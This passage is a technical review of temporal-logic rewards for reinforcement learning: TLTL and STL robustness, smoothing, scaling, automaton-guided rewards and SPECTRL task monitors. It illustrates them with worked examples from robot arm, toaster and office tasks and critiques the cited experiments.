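| signal temporal logic (STL) | predicates | yes | infinite | required |
| bounded LTL | propositions | no | finite | required |
| LTLf | propositions | no | finite | none |
| TLTL | predicates | yes | finite, any length | optional |

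They object to compulsory time bounds for a practical reason. To have a robot put a beer in the fridge, the designer would need to state how long the robot may take to open the door, place the bottle and close the door. If one of these limits is too tight for the robot's motors, no policy can satisfy the formula, even though the robot could do the job with more time.

This objection applies only to the strict version of STL. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, treat STL's time bounds as optional, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) allows intervals with no upper bound. On finite trajectories, such versions of STL differ little from TLTL, which essentially combines the grammar of LTLf with STL's method of grading a signal.

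### The rules for robustness

$\rho(\varphi; t, e)$ denotes the robustness of $\varphi$ on the trajectory from step $t$ through step $e-1$. The rules define it recursively, starting from the predicates.

| Formula | Robustness $\rho(\,\cdot\,; t, e)$ |
|---|---|
| $f(s) < b$ | $b - f(s_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi; t, e)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | $\min\big(\rho(\varphi; t, e),\, \rho(\psi; t, e)\big)$ |
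| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | $\max\big(\rho(\varphi; t, e),\, \rho(\psi; t, e)\big)$ |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\max_{t \le t' < e}\, \rho(\varphi; t', e)$ |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\min_{t \le t' < e}\, \rho(\varphi; t', e)$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\max_{t \le t' < e}\, \min\big(\rho(\psi; t', e),\, \min_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi; t'', t')\big)$ |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{T}\,\psi$ | $\max_{t \le t' < e}\, \min\big(\rho(\psi; t', e),\, \max_{t \le t'' < t'} \rho(\varphi; t'', t')\big)$ |

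"And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the minimum score over the time steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum. "Until" requires $\varphi$ at every step before $t'$, so it takes a minimum over those steps, while "then" requires $\varphi$ at only one of them, so it takes a maximum. If there are no steps before $t'$, the inner minimum imposes no condition and the inner maximum is minus infinity.

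A positive robustness guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it doesn't. Zero leaves the question open.

Consider an agent that takes four steps in the continuous office, where both the coffee and the office have a radius of 0.2.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the coffee | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Distance to the office | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
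| Robustness of $c$ | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Robustness of $o$ | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

To grade $c\,\mathsf{T}\,o$, we try each step as the moment of delivery. Step 3 is the best choice. The office scores −0.3 there, the coffee's best earlier score is 0.1, and the smaller of the two is −0.3. So the agent fetched the coffee and missed the office by 0.3. If it visits the same four places in reverse order, the best score is only −1.8. The score therefore depends on the order of the visits as well as how close the agent came to the coffee and the office.

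### Ranking attempts that fail

A simpler task shows how robustness changes what the agent learns. The agent has to eventually reach a goal of radius 0.2, so the formula is $\mathsf{F}(D_g < 0.2)$, where $D_g$ is the distance to the goal. By the rules, its robustness is 0.2 minus the smallest distance on the trajectory. Three trajectories with closest distances of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 score −0.8, −0.3 and +0.1, while a pass/fail reward gives them 0, 0 and 1.

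Li and colleagues learn from these scores with relative entropy policy search (REPS). This method looks for a new distribution over trajectories with the highest expected reward, but limits how far it may move from the current one:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[R(\tau)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) < \epsilon.$$

Here $q$ is the distribution that the current policy produces, and $R(\tau)$ is the reward of a whole trajectory $\tau$. The solution gives each sampled trajectory the weight

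$$p_i = \frac{\exp(R_i/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j/\eta)},$$

where the limit $\epsilon$ and the rewards together determine $\eta$. A small $\eta$ concentrates the weight on the best trajectories, and a large one spreads it out.

With $\eta = 0.5$, the three trajectories get the following weights. The lower half of the table replaces the success with a third failure, which came within 0.3 of the goal.

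| Closest distance | Robustness | Weight | Pass/fail reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.79 |
| | | | | |
| 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.33 |

Pass/fail scoring works well when one of the three attempts succeeds, and at this $\eta$ it gives the success more weight than robustness does. When all three fail, pass/fail weights them equally for any $\eta$, so the agent learns nothing about which direction is better, while robustness still ranks the attempts.

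The weights then determine the new policy. At each time step $t$, the policy draws the action from a normal distribution with mean $K_t s_t + k_t$. The agent keeps $K_t$ fixed and updates $k_t$, the part of the action that does not depend on the state, to the weighted average of the values in the samples:

$$k_t' = \sum_i p_i\, k_{i,t}.$$

Suppose the three failed attempts used the values 0, 1 and 2 at some step. With a pass/fail reward, all three count equally and the new mean is 1. With robustness as the reward, the new mean is about 1.4, closer to the value used in the attempt that came nearest to succeeding. The algorithm updates the spread of the distribution with the same weights.

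Robustness eases the problem of sparse reward if its predicates measure something useful. A proposition such as "the light is on" has no natural measure of distance, so a designer who codes it as 0 or 1 gets only a pass/fail reward for that part of the task. Distances can also be misleading. An agent on the wrong side of a wall may be very close to the office in a straight line, but taking the route to the door would first lower its score.

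Maximising expected robustness is also a different objective from maximising the satisfaction probability, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out for a closely related reward. Suppose one policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.05, while another succeeds in 80% of attempts with a margin of 0.2 and fails by 0.05 in the rest. The second policy has the higher expected robustness, 0.15 against 0.05, but the lower satisfaction probability. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), which infers TLTL formulas from demonstrations, avoids rewarding extra margin by penalising only trajectories that violate the formula. The penalty combines a fixed amount for any violation with an amount that depends on the violation's depth.

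### One grade for the whole trajectory

Li and colleagues state the main limitation of their reward. Robustness depends on the entire trajectory, so the agent can only receive the reward at the end, and it has no "cost-to-go", the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so many methods reduce noise by judging each action only by the rewards that follow it. A version of REPS does this by computing new weights at every time step. With a single reward at the end, however, the sum of future rewards is the same at every step, because there are no earlier rewards to leave out.

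With TLTL the reward is still delayed, so the agent computes one weight per trajectory and applies it to every action, whether or not the action helped, as a plain policy gradient does on the forty-step errand.

In *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) criticise rewards computed from whole sequences for this reason, but also call them sparse. Calling them sparse is hard to reconcile with the example above, where three failures receive three different rewards, so the reward is delayed but not sparse. Cho and colleagues treat the two problems separately, using robustness to make the feedback less sparse and another step to handle the delay.

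### The bottleneck sets the score

The rules are nested minima and maxima, so a trajectory's robustness always equals the value of one predicate at one moment, up to sign. Small changes to the rest of the trajectory would not affect the score.

In the four-step example, that predicate was the distance to the office at step 3. Suppose a less practised agent misses the coffee by 0.5 and later misses the office by 2.0. Its score on $c\,\mathsf{T}\,o$ is −2.0. Getting closer to the coffee doesn't raise the score until the agent misses the office by less than 0.5. After that, the coffee miss sets the score. If the agent also cuts through a decoration to a depth of 3.0, the collision sets the score, and getting closer to the coffee or the office doesn't yet raise it.

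Li and colleagues regard this as a strength because it directs the agent's effort to the most critical subtasks. A weighted sum of distances does not do this. The designer has to choose its weights carefully, or an agent can make up for a collision by ending a little closer to the goal. Taking the minimum prevents a good score on one requirement from compensating for a violation of another.

The drawback is that progress can go unrewarded. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner note that when several requirements apply at once, the minimum hides improvement in all but the one that currently limits the score. An agent that approaches the coffee better gets no credit if it does worse at the office in the same attempt. On long tasks, with many requirements, most useful variations are likely to go unrewarded.

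Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, replaced the minima and maxima with averages. Two of them had also worked on TLTL. In one of their examples, three signals rise above a threshold by the same amount but stay there for different lengths of time. Ordinary robustness gives all three 0.5, while the averaged version gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The averaged version always has the same sign as ordinary robustness, so it still separates success from failure.

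They also tested how well the resulting plans withstand disturbance. A simulated robot had to visit two regions within set times, and they added random noise to its planned movements in 100 simulations. Plans that maximised a smoothed form of ordinary robustness failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for plans that maximised the averaged version. The smoothed plan touched the centre of each region at a single moment, whereas the averaged one stayed for several steps, which left more room for error. But averaging also changes the agent's goal from "eventually visit the region" to, in effect, "visit it early and stay as long as possible", which a designer may not want.

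Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, kept the minimum and maximum but smoothed them, using

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}$$

and a matching formula for the minimum. The smooth version has a gradient, which shows how a small change in each state along the trajectory would alter the score. Their method moves every sampled trajectory a short distance in that direction and then shifts the policy towards the improved trajectories. It doesn't solve the problem of delay. The gradient may indicate that the agent should have been further left at step 150, but not which earlier actions would have taken it there, and the policy update still uses one weight per trajectory.

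The approximation can exceed the true maximum by as much as $(\ln n)/\beta$. If an agent stays just outside the goal for 200 steps with a robustness of −0.05 throughout, the smooth score with $\beta = 10$ is about +0.48, which looks like a comfortable success even though the agent never reached the goal. A larger $\beta$ reduces the error but brings back the sharp corners that the smoothing was meant to remove.

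### Predicates on different scales

The minimum compares numbers that may have different units. The predicates $D_g < 0.2$ in metres and $D_g < 20$ in centimetres are equivalent, but the second has 100 times the robustness.

For example, a robot may measure its gripper's position from 0 (closed) to 100 (open) and its arm's distance from the target in metres. If the gripper should be above 90 and is at 70, it scores −20. If the arm is 0.3 metres off target, it scores −0.3. The agent will work only on the gripper until it is within 0.3 units of the threshold, which is unnecessarily precise. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may work only on one subtask and fail to improve on the others. They rescaled the predicates by hand and left automatic rescaling to future work.

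In REPS, multiplying the whole reward by 100 would also multiply $\eta$ by 100 and leave the weights unchanged, so only the relative scales inside the formula matter.

Bad scaling also distorts the grades of successful trajectories. In an example by Mehdipour and colleagues, a robot must have a position above 5, on a scale from 0 to 10, and a battery level above 30, on a scale from 0 to 100. At position 6, the robustness is 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100, so a barely sufficient charge scores as well as a full one. Mehdipour and colleagues call normalization "essential in practice".

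Dividing every margin by the same large number can make a safe value look close to a violation. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), which concerns the search for inputs that make a system break its requirements, gives an example with a vehicle's speed and engine revolutions. The speed is far from its limit, with a margin of 45, but on a common scale that runs up to 2,100 because of the revolutions, this margin shrinks to about 0.02. Scaling by the range of the relevant part of the formula avoids this problem.

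*Video2STL* (2026) automates the rescaling. It divides each formula's robustness by its typical magnitude in sample data, then applies $\tanh$ to bring the result between −1 and 1. Both steps preserve each formula's boundary between success and failure. The method then averages the rescaled values instead of taking their minimum, so progress on any formula raises the average, but a positive average no longer guarantees that the agent satisfies every formula.

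### A simulated arm

Li and colleagues first tested TLTL on a simulated three-joint robot arm that moves in a plane. The agent observes the joint angles, joint velocities and hand position. It sets the joint velocities, and the simulator adds noise to them.

In the first task, the hand has to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two circular obstacles:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,(D_g < 0.2) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,(D_1 > r_1 \wedge D_2 > r_2),$$

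where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the distances from the centres of the obstacles and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their radii. As in LTLf, "eventually always" depends only on the last step, and so does its robustness. The grade is therefore the smaller of two numbers: 0.2 minus the final distance from the goal, and the smallest clearance from an obstacle at any time.

In the second task, the hand has to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order while avoiding three obstacles. The formula combines "then" for the order, "until" to forbid early visits, and a clause for each goal to forbid returning to it:

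$$\mathsf{G}\,\big(g_i \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg g_i\big).$$

Taken literally, this clause is stricter than a ban on return visits, because it requires the hand to leave the red goal on the next step. Since the hand must be inside the goal at one step and outside it at the next, the robustness can't exceed half the distance the hand moves in one step.

In the first task, each trajectory lasted 200 steps and training took 200 updates. In the second, both numbers were 500. The paper's text gives 30 trajectories per update but a figure caption gives 20, so training on the second task took either 15,000 or 10,000 trajectories. Li and colleagues trained each agent with four random seeds.

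The experiments compared the TLTL reward with two others, one discrete and one continuous. In the first task, the discrete reward was 5 at the goal, −2 in an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. In the second, it was 5 for visiting the goals in the right order and −5 for the wrong order. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by grid search. In the second task, both of these rewards also relied on an extra record of the goals already visited. During training, the hand could pass through obstacles but was penalized for it, which worked better than ending the attempt at the first contact.

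| Task | TLTL robustness | Continuous reward | Discrete reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and stay | best | comparable when well tuned | worse |
| Three goals in order | best by a considerable margin | worse | learned no useful policy |

Li and colleagues put the failure of the discrete reward down to sparse returns, which fits the arithmetic of the four-stage errand.

They also trained agents on the discrete and continuous rewards with the version of REPS that uses cost-to-go, which TLTL can't use. This improved results only slightly at this level of noise, so the lack of cost-to-go was not much of a handicap in these tasks. It could matter more with more noise or many more steps.

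Li and colleagues made all these comparisons by TLTL robustness, which they also computed for the trajectories that agents had learned from the other rewards. They did so because returns on different scales are not comparable and a positive robustness guarantees success. However, only one of the agents had trained on robustness. Average robustness also mixes how often an agent fails with how badly it fails. An agent that reaches every goal but grazes an obstacle counts as a failure, as does one that never moves. A success rate for each agent would have been more informative.

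Berducci and colleagues argue that comparing rewards requires an external, unbiased measure. Their measure gives one point if the agent meets all the safety requirements, half a point for reaching the target and up to a quarter point for comfort, such as smooth steering. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also uses an external measure in a benchmark that includes a TLTL reward.

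### A robot that makes toast

The second experiment in the 2016 paper used Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. It had to put a slice of bread into a toaster with one arm and let go at the right moment. The state has 21 dimensions, including the joint angles, the pose of the hand and the position of the gripper. The formula has four parts:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{table} \vee \mathit{toaster}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{slot} \;\wedge\; (\mathit{closed}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{slot}) \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,(\mathit{slot} \Rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\mathit{open}).$$

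The arm must never hit the table or the toaster, it must reach the slot, the gripper must stay closed until then, and it must stay open afterwards. By the rules, the robustness of the whole formula is the minimum over the four parts. With $\rho_t$ for the robustness of a predicate at step $t$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
&\min_t\, \min\big(-\rho_t(\mathit{table}),\, -\rho_t(\mathit{toaster})\big),\\
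&\max_t\, \rho_t(\mathit{slot}),\\
&\max_t\, \min\big(\rho_t(\mathit{slot}),\, \min_{t'<t} \rho_{t'}(\mathit{closed})\big),\\
&\min_t\, \max\big(-\rho_t(\mathit{slot}),\, \min_{t'>t} \rho_{t'}(\mathit{open})\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The paper prints a maximum in place of the inner minimum on the first line, presumably by mistake. With a maximum, the arm would satisfy this part by avoiding either the table or the toaster, which rules out almost nothing because the arm can hardly be in both at once.

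Li and colleagues removed the toaster during training and penalised the arm for entering the space the toaster would occupy. Each attempt lasted 100 steps, or about six seconds. The robot made ten attempts per update for 80 updates, or 800 attempts and about 80 minutes of movement in total.

For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that combines the distance from the slot, the distance from the toaster and the position of the gripper. It rewards a closed gripper until the hand comes within three centimetres of the slot, and an open one after that. They tuned its three coefficients manually because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would take too long.

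In the final test, the policy trained with TLTL succeeded in all ten trials. The one trained with the hand-made reward failed to learn the task because it never got the timing of the gripper right. This test counted successes, whereas the simulations were scored by robustness. Ten successes in ten trials rule out, at the usual 95% level, a true success rate below about 74%. The test is weaker evidence about hand-made rewards in general, because better coefficients might have worked. But such coefficients are hard to find on a real robot, and TLTL avoids the need to search for them.

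### Robustness without memory

The toast task requires memory as well as a suitable reward, because the gripper should be closed on the way to the slot and open afterwards. In the three-goal task, the hand may pass through the same place on its way to different goals. TLTL scores the finished trajectory correctly in both tasks, but the score comes after the last action, so the agent can't use it to work out which stage it is in.

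The policies in the 2016 experiments partly make up for this by having separate parameters for every time step. They can learn to move toward the red goal during the first 150 steps and toward the green one after that. This works as long as each stage takes about the same time in every attempt. If something delays the arm, the policy still switches to the green goal at step 150, even if the hand hasn't reached the red one.

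In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) tested the TLTL reward without such a clock. A simulated robot moved in two dimensions for 40 steps per attempt, and a single neural network chose its actions from its position and remaining fuel. They compared the TLTL reward with their own method, SPECTRL, which also uses graded rewards but tells the policy which subtasks are complete. For each method, they measured the probability of satisfying the task.

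On three of the shorter tasks, TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL in at least some runs, although SPECTRL learned two of them faster. One of these tasks was to go from (5, 0) to (5, 10) and back, past an obstacle in the middle. A robot can do this without memory by going up one side of the obstacle and down the other. The next task adds a third destination, (10, 0). At (5, 0) the robot now has to go up if it hasn't visited (5, 10) and right if it has. On this task and two longer ones, TLTL performed poorly, while SPECTRL got close to 100% in nearly every run.

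*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) reports a similar result in a building with 16 rooms, where the TLTL reward did badly because most of the tasks need a policy with memory. These tests don't reproduce the original paper's policies, so they shouldn't count against its results on the arm and the toaster. They do show that a good method of scoring trajectories doesn't replace a record of progress through the task.

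Researchers still use TLTL for tasks that end. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (2022), for example, applies it to controlling several agents. In the 2016 paper, Li and colleagues suggested using automata to guide exploration and learning, and Cho and colleagues now give the policy the state of an automaton built from the TLTL formula.

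## Turning the grade into step-by-step rewards, 2016 to 2026

TLTL gives the agent one grade at the end of an attempt and no information about which stage of the task it has reached. Researchers have tried to fix both problems while keeping the graded score. The first to try used signal temporal logic (STL), which has time bounds and grades attempts in the same way as TLTL. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, wanted to apply Q-learning, but it needs a reward after every action and a state that contains all the relevant history, and a robustness score provides neither.

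### A window of recent history

Their formulas have the form $\mathsf{F}_{[0,T]}\,\varphi$ or $\mathsf{G}_{[0,T]}\,\varphi$, where $\varphi$ concerns a short stretch of time. For example, an agent may have to visit regions $A$ and $B$ within every two time units. Checking this at one moment takes three consecutive positions, so the agent's state consists of its last three positions. In general, if $\varphi$ covers a time $h$ and each step takes $\Delta t$, the state holds the last

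$$\tau = \lceil h/\Delta t \rceil + 1$$

positions. Each such window has its own robustness $r_t$, and the robustness of the whole formula is the maximum of these numbers for "eventually" or the minimum for "always".

The window supplies the missing memory but greatly increases the number of states. To know whether it fetched coffee at any time in the last 19 steps, an agent in an office of 100 cells would need windows of 20 positions. With four possible moves per step, there are up to 27 trillion such windows, compared with 300 pairs of cell and automaton state. Li and colleagues objected in 2017 that the method scales badly to large or continuous state spaces.

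### From a maximum to a sum

Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards rather than their maximum, so Aksaray and colleagues approximated the maximum with $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{t} e^{\beta r_t}$. This smooth approximation exceeds the true maximum of $n$ numbers by at most $(\ln n)/\beta$. Li and colleagues later applied it to TLTL.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) states that the matching formula for a minimum can underestimate the true minimum by up to the same amount. Li and colleagues show that each layer of maxima or minima in a nested formula adds its own such error.

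The logarithm is an increasing function, so whichever trajectory has the largest sum also has the largest logarithm. Aksaray and colleagues drop the logarithm and give the agent one term of the sum at each step:

$$R_t = \begin{cases} e^{\beta r_t} & \text{for "eventually"},\\ -e^{-\beta r_t} & \text{for "always"}.\end{cases}$$

The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects the rewards. In the four-step attempt from the continuous office, the robustness of "at the coffee" was −1.8, 0.1, −0.8 and −1.8. The rewards for eventually reaching the coffee would be as follows.

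| $\beta$ | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Estimate of the maximum (true value 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 2.72 | 0.0003 | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.10 |
| 50 | $8 \times 10^{-40}$ | 148 | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ | $8 \times 10^{-40}$ | 0.10 |

A small $\beta$ gives useful intermediate rewards but a poor estimate. With $\beta = 50$, the value Aksaray and colleagues use in their experiments, the estimate is excellent, but every step away from the coffee earns practically nothing. The reward is then almost as sparse as a pass/fail reward, even though the agent receives it at every step. They acknowledge that a larger $\beta$ slows learning.

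Dropping the logarithm can also make the agent prefer a worse policy when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy always gets 0.1 inside the coffee's edge. Another hits the exact centre one time in ten, for a robustness of 0.2, and otherwise misses by 1.0. Counting only the best step of each attempt, the first policy has an expected reward of $e^{5} \approx 148$ and the second $0.1 \times e^{10} \approx 2{,}200$. The agent would choose the second, whose expected robustness is −0.88. Aksaray and colleagues prove that their method comes within about $(\ln n)/\beta$ of the best expected robustness, but the proof treats the logarithm of an average as the average of a logarithm, which is valid only when each policy leads to a single outcome.

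The experiments tested two objectives on small grids where an action had its intended effect 93% of the time. One objective used the robustness itself. The other approximated the satisfaction probability by replacing the robustness with 1 for satisfaction and 0 for violation.

| Task | Training episodes | Objective | Satisfaction probability | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 7 steps | 1,700 | pass/fail | 0.999 | 0.523 |
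| | | robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Keep visiting $A$ and $B$ | 2,000 | pass/fail | 0.732 | 0.084 |
| | | robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

In the second task, the agent trained on robustness also satisfied the formula more often. Aksaray and colleagues say this is because the agent earned partial credit for almost alternating between the regions, while the pass/fail agent had to search at random.

This is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, with "always", the pass/fail reward is −1 for each violated window and nearly 0 otherwise, so maximising it minimises the average number of violations, not the chance of having any. Second, the learning rate shrinks as $0.95^k$ in episode $k$ and falls below 0.01 by the 90th episode, so the agents learned almost everything in the first few per cent of their training. The learning rates add up to 19, whereas the convergence theorem that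 Aksaray and colleagues rely on requires their sum to be infinite.

### The robustness of the next transition

An automaton provides memory more efficiently than a window. *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) translates TLTL formulas into automata whose transitions have guards. A guard is a condition on the current state, such as "at the coffee and not on a decoration", that must hold for the transition to occur. Guards contain no temporal operators, so the agent can compute their robustness at each step without waiting for the rest of the trajectory.

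In the 2017 version, the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it satisfies a guard that leads out of the current automaton state. This breaks a long task into stages, but each stage still has a pass/fail reward. In a simulated kitchen with 62 possible actions, the agent had to find an apple and put it in the fridge. It failed to learn from the simplest formula because the reward was too sparse. Formulas that spelled out more intermediate steps led to higher success rates.

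The following year, Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, used the robustness itself as the reward:

$$r\big((s,u),(s',u')\big) = \rho(s', D_u), \qquad D_u = \bigvee_{v \ne u} \psi_{u,v},$$

where $\psi_{u,v}$ is the guard on the transition from $u$ to $v$. $D_u$ is true when the automaton can leave $u$ by any of its exits, so its robustness measures how close the agent is to the nearest exit.

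Suppose an agent in the continuous office has no coffee yet, so the automaton is in $u_0$. The coffee is 1.0 to the east and a decoration is 0.7 to the north. Both have a radius of 0.2, and the agent moves 0.3 per step. The automaton moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on $c \wedge \neg d$ and to failure on $d$.

| | Step east | Step north |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the coffee | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Distance to the decoration | 0.76 | 0.40 |
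| Robustness of $c \wedge \neg d$ | −0.50 | −0.84 |
| Robustness of $d$ | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| Reward, counting both exits | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Reward, counting only the exit to $u_1$ | −0.50 | −0.84 |

If $D_u$ includes both exits, as the definition implies, the agent earns more by walking towards the decoration. Leaving out the exit to failure fixes this. The agent then gets feedback on its first move, long before it reaches the coffee, which eases the problems of sparse and delayed reward within each stage.

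Another problem arises when the agent picks up the coffee, because the reward then starts to measure its distance from the office instead. Suppose the office is 2.0 away. An agent that hovers just outside the coffee, at a distance of 0.21, loses 0.01 per step, or 0.4 over 40 steps. An agent that picks up the coffee and walks straight to the office collects about −4.3 in total, because it spends several steps far from its new goal. Hovering therefore scores better unless the agent gets a large enough bonus for completing the task. The definition of the reward doesn't specify whether it gets one, because the accepting state has no exits.

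Li and colleagues trained one arm of a simulated Baxter robot to visit three disks within 100 steps, either in a fixed order or in any order, and the robot completed its tasks. Its state was the arm's seven joint angles and the positions of the disks relative to the gripper. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that also measured the distance to the next disk. Some agents also learned from 50 human demonstrations. The table gives the average number of steps to finish each task over ten trials.

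| Reward | Demonstrations | Fixed order | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| automaton | yes | 36.5 | 34.3 |
| automaton | no | 35.7 | 34.1 |
| hand-made | yes | 100 | 93.2 |
| hand-made | no | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The two rewards are very similar, so the large gap probably has more to do with memory. The hand-made reward tracked which disks had already been visited, but its agents trained on the original MDP, whose state does not include that information, so they could not tell when approaching the red disk was good and when it was bad.

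Li and colleagues also started each episode in a random automaton state, so the agent could practise reaching the last disk before it had learned to reach the first. This is similar to starting an agent next to the goal and working backwards. Random starts require no demonstration, because the designer can set the automaton to any state.

### Rewarding progress as well as closeness

With several agents, it is also unclear which of them deserves the credit. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* deals with this by comparing the robustness after a step with an estimate of what it would have been if one agent had stayed idle:

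$$r^i_\rho = \rho(x_{t+1}, D_{u_{t+1}}) - \rho(\hat{x}^i_{t+1}, D_{\hat{u}^i_{t+1}}).$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the state of the whole team, and the hats mark what would have resulted if agent $i$ had done nothing. $D$ leaves out exits to failure, but not other exits that move the team backwards. For example, if two robots have met where they must do a job together and one walks away, the automaton leaves its current state and the robustness term can be positive.

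A second term therefore pays for progress through the automaton:

$$r_J = J(u_t) - J(u_{t+1}),$$

where $J(u)$ is the length of the shortest path from $u$ to an accepting state. If every transition has length 1, picking up the coffee in the office task earns 1, and losing it would cost 1.

In the experiment, two robots in a 5 × 5 grid had three jobs to do. Each robot could do one job alone, and the third required both robots and could be done only after at least one of the other two. Each reward had 500 training runs of 10,000 episodes each.

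| Extra reward | Runs that found the optimal policies |
|---|---|
| none | 70.2% |
| robustness term | 68.4% |
| robustness term and progress term | 83.0% |

The robustness term made no clear difference by itself, since a difference of 1.8 percentage points could be chance with 500 runs. The improvement came when the progress term was added. No runs used the progress term alone, so it may account for the entire gain. A team without memory never found the optimal policies, but it also used a different learning algorithm.

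### Task monitors

Jothimurugan and colleagues took another route in SPECTRL, which they first presented in 2019. They replaced the general temporal operators with four constructions: achieve a condition, do one task and then another, do either of two tasks, and keep a condition true throughout. In their notation, the office task is

$$\texttt{achieve}\,(c\,;\,o)\ \texttt{ensuring}\ \neg d.$$

A compiler turns this into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that store real numbers. One register holds how well the agent reached the coffee, another how well it reached the office, and a third its smallest clearance from a decoration so far. The agent sees both the registers and the automaton state, and it decides when to count a subtask as complete. An agent that has just entered the coffee's radius can move on at once or go closer to the centre for a better score.

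If the attempt ends in the accepting state, the reward is the minimum of the registers. Otherwise it is

$$\max_{j}\,\alpha(s_j, u, v_j) + 2C_u\,(d_u - D) + C_\ell,$$

where $u$ is the last automaton state, $v_j$ holds the registers and $\alpha$ measures how close the agent came to the next transition while in $u$. The number $d_u$ counts the transitions on the longest path to $u$, and $D$ is the largest such number. $C_u$ bounds the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$ is a lower bound on the reward for completing the task.

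If $C_u = 5$, $C_\ell = 0$ and $D = 2$, and we ignore the decorations, an attempt that misses the coffee by 0.3 scores $-0.3 - 20 = -20.3$. One that gets the coffee but misses the office by 1.3 scores $-1.3 - 10 = -11.3$. An attempt that gets the coffee always scores at least as well as one that doesn't, however badly the agent does at the office, so the agent has no incentive to hover outside the coffee.

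Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the extra terms never reverse the order of two trajectories with different unshaped rewards. This guarantees the same optimal policy in a deterministic environment, but when outcomes vary, the terms can still reverse the order of two policies' average rewards. With the numbers above, suppose one policy delivers the coffee with a margin of 0.1 in 90% of attempts and misses the first coffee by 0.3 in the rest. Its average score is about −1.94. A second policy delivers with the same margin in only 82% of attempts, but in the rest it gets the coffee and misses the office by 0.3. Its average is about −1.77, so it ranks higher despite delivering the coffee less often.

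The shaped reward was especially important on the longer tasks on which TLTL failed. Without this reward, the agent could learn only if it reached the accepting state by chance, which was unlikely when it had to visit several destinations in order.

Task monitors ease the problems of missing memory and sparse reward, but the reward still comes at the end of the attempt. SPECTRL uses augmented random search, which makes small random changes to the policy's parameters and compares the total rewards of whole attempts, so it can work without identifying which actions helped. *DistSPECTRL* (2022) notes that it isn't immediately clear how to use SPECTRL with common methods such as PPO and DDPG, which learn from individual steps.

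### A running grade

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) also uses registers, but its monitor gives a reward at every step. It evaluates LTLf formulas on a scale from 0 to 1, using a labelling function that returns a degree for each proposition instead of true or false. "Not" becomes one minus the value, and the other operators use minima and maxima, which the monitor updates as the trajectory unfolds. If an agent's closeness to the coffee is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 on three successive steps, the monitor for "eventually coffee" gives rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9.

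An action that improves on the previous best raises the current reward and all later ones, so its effect is visible immediately. For safety formulas, a violation replaces all further rewards with a fixed value of zero or less, so later successes can't make up for it.

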